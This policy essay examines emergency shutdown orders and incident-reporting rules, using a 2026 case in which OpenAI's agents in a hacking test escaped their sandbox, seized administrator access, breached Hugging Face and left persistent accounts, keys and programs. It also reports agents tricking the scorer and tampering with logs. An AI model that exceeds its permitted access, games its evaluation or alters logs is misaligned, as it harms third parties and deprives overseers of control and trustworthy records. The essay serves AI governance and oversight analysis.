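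| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could a government have ordered a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access | Only if OpenAI had reported it |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop | Only if OpenAI had reported it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the package server, and take it offline | Only if OpenAI had reported it |
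| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access | No, because nobody knew whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | No, for the same reason |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test | Yes, but the attack is over |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. After the discovery on 5 July, staff rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they had found and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

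Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even a rule requiring a report within 24 hours would have been too slow to stop this. The attack also took place over a weekend, when an authority would have needed officials on duty who could issue an order.

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that its AI-assisted monitoring had spotted the intrusion and that it had told law enforcement, but that it did not yet know which model was behind the agents. For a week after the cutoff, even a government that knew about the attack would have had no developer to send an order to. OpenAI then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored,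 and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access inside the company's own systems. An order the next day might still have helped if OpenAI had been unwilling to act. But OpenAI stopped the tests itself, so an order would mainly have ensured that the company preserved the evidence and didn't restart too soon.

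OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after learning what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different attack. If the claim is right, a day would have been enough for staff who could stop a test themselves, but not for a government that had to wait 48 hours for a report.

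### When the reporting clock starts

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, according to Anadolu Agency. California also allows 15 days, but the state's November recommendations would reduce this to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe were imminent, Al Bayan reports.

These differences would have mattered in July. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June within 48 hours, officials would have known by 29 June, 12 days before the breach. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Counted from the discovery on 5 July, the deadlines would have been 7 July and 20 July.

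But probably neither event would have counted as a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that use the same definition of such incidents. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm to people or property on a scale the breach didn't reach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

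KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says more firmly that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's wording seems to favour Arnold and Llerena, who point out that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. When they wrote in July, they also couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) later reported that agents had tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats and to tamper with logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it is still hard to show that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

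Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what officials could learn from an incident. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. The events of 5 July would probably qualify on all three counts. Arnold and Llerena would allow slower reporting of many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff could concentrate on repairs. That makes sense for the full report, but an authority that might need to order a halt should still get a short notice immediately. Arnold and Llerena suggest such a notice for cases where full reporting would interfere with repairs.

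It is unclear when the US government learned of OpenAI's role. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no date. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had notified federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment.

The delay may have been much longer in Australia. The agents reportedly accessed a system of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI reportedly told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. It isn't clear from these dates when OpenAI noticed the access. If it found out on 9 September, it could have met even a 24-hour reporting deadline, and only better monitoring would have helped, but if it knew in June, the problem was slow reporting.

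### Deciding before the investigation ends

An authority would have to decide long before anyone fully understood the incident. According to The Decoder, METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach with the research group Redwood Research, accepts that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would want to know whether copies of the model had colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

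A temporary halt needs much less evidence. Officials could act once they knew who ran the system and that it was still operating outside its permitted limits. They could consider the causes later, when deciding whether to extend the order. Waiting for certainty could make the order come too late. On the Institute for Security and Technology's severity scale, for example, level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work, so a law that set its threshold at level 5 would trigger an order only when it was useless.

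Early evidence won't help if the people who receive it explain it away. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network, but they saw no need to stop. They had a plausible explanation, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Officials could make the same mistake, especially if they had approved the model or their government was relying on it. In several of the failures the AI Futures Project imagines for Plan A, the monitoring works but the people in charge underestimate the danger.

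One remedy is to make stopping the default, as OpenAI now does for severe alarms. If one severe alarm in 50 were real and each false one halted a test for six hours, the developer would lose about 12 days of testing for every real incident it caught. That is a modest loss if it prevents another Hugging Face breach. The same downtime would be too much for a model that a hospital used all day, so automatic stops are better suited to training and testing than to public services.

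Even with a default, someone still has to decide whether an alarm is false. The developer could require a second opinion from a person who isn't responsible for the test's schedule, and keep a written record of the reason for dismissing the alarm. An investigator could then see whether staff had accepted the same excuse several times. These steps would make a warning harder to ignore quietly, though they wouldn't force a determined minister or executive to take it seriously.

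### What an order cannot reach

OpenAI took nine days to finish shutting down the models involved, although it wanted to stop them and controlled the computers. It halted the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Then it found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

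Shutting down a model doesn't remove what its agents have left behind. OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. At Hugging Face, an agent had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. When agents on a different model regained access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, they used a key and code left over from the earlier activity. An order that covered only the first model would not have covered those agents. An emergency order should also require the developer to find and disable accounts, keys and programs that the agents created.

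Copies of the weights are harder to deal with. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. Somani and colleagues add that developers may be unable to monitor how people use or alter an open model, so problems could take longer to notice.

Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it thought would normally take days. No emergency order to a developer could have switched off Hugging Face's copy. That helped the investigation in July, but it would be dangerous if an attacker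 had the copy. An order against a hosted model could also take away a tool that investigators were using, so officials might let a few approved security teams keep access.

A US order would not bind a laboratory in China. China's own National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House proposes that international organisations prepare crisis procedures that they could use without first negotiating an agreement between states. Such procedures could get a warning to Beijing or Washington faster, but the government that received it would still have to act on it.

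An order could also harm people who depend on the model. If a hospital used it to sort urgent cases or a utility used it to balance an electricity grid, a sudden halt might be more dangerous than the fault. Moving customers to an earlier version, as the Kill Switch Act would allow, might not help if that version had the same fault. OpenAI judged that it also had to stop models derived from the one that led the attack. A hospital would be safer with a backup from another developer, or with staff who could manage without AI for a day.

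Organisations could prepare for attacks and shutdowns. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises them to check whether they could spot an AI inside their network and shut it down quickly. A hospital that did this would also find out which of its services would stop in a shutdown.

An emergency order is useful only while people can still regain control of the system, and in some incidents that may be impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates these incidents from those in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. He argues that the risk of an impossible case calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack.

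### Would a mandatory switch make companies less careful?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that the Kill Switch Act would not stop incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him as saying that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The July timeline supports him, because no official could have identified the developer before the attack ended. Even if one had, the bill's exclusion for testing might have prevented an order.

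Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", where developers would meet the government's standard and stop competing to do better. Newsom similarly argued in 2024 that the shutdown bill he was vetoing could give the public a false sense of security. The size of this effect is hard to know. But competition had not made OpenAI careful enough by July 2026. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on how its staff used them for coding, and much less on tests like ExploitGym.

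Thierer cites drones as an example of the harm heavy regulation can do. He argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. The example applies better to an expert veto than to this bill, which would let companies release models without prior approval.

The bill's sponsors have not directly answered Thierer's point about speed. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so models need kill switches and the government needs clear authority to use them. Moran wants development to continue but says that people must keep the ability to control what they build. Their argument best supports requiring companies to maintain a working kill switch, because a company could also use it without waiting for a government order. OpenAI's nine-day shutdown suggests that even a willing company could benefit from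 the requirement.

### Why a company might report late

A developer that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a shutdown would cost it $200 million, and half of all reports lead to one. Reporting then costs $100 million on average. If the developer stays silent, it faces a 10% chance that officials find out after 84 days, order the same shutdown and fine it $2 million for each of those days, the maximum for breaking the Kill Switch Act's general rules. Getting caught would cost $368 million, but silence would cost only about $37 million on average.

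Legal protection could make reporting cheaper. If a developer that reported promptly and had already contained the problem faced only a 10% chance of a shutdown order, reporting would cost an average of $20 million, less than silence. Alternatively, if mandatory logs and outside evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 40%, silence would cost an average of about $147 million, more than reporting would cost without legal protection.

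Since the 1970s, American aviation has given legal protection to pilots who report their own violations. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI would make developers less afraid of fines, but many would fear a shutdown more. The authority would have to promise to consider what a developer had already done to contain the system. It could not promise never to issue an order, because a company could then report a dangerous model and keep it running.

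California already protects companies from some of the embarrassment. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, and its emergency services office lets companies submit them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute also lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Confidentiality makes reporting easier, but it prevents the public from knowing how often containment fails. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed such failures, according to KQED, though other developers may also have had some. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

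A badly designed reporting duty could even discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies would have an incentive to do a poor risk assessment, or none at all, if they had to report only what the assessment revealed and the law set no minimum standard for it.

Mandatory logs would help most with deciding whether to issue an order, because investigators could quickly reconstruct what an agent had done, as Hugging Face did. They would also make it easier to prove that a company had known about an incident and failed to report it. But they wouldn't help anyone notice an incident sooner unless staff or software checked them as the agents worked. The developer would have to store them where agents could not change them. OpenAI says that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors saw, but another model might manage to alter such logs.

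Rehearsals could speed up both the decision and the shutdown. In RAND's exercises, participants act as senior US officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. This gives them practice in deciding, but it doesn't show whether a developer can find and stop every copy of a model. California's recommended tests of shutdown procedures could show that. A realistic drill might begin with an unexpected call on a Saturday evening and end only when the developer had accounted for every copy. If OpenAI had run such a drill before July, it might have found the version it overlooked until 29 July.
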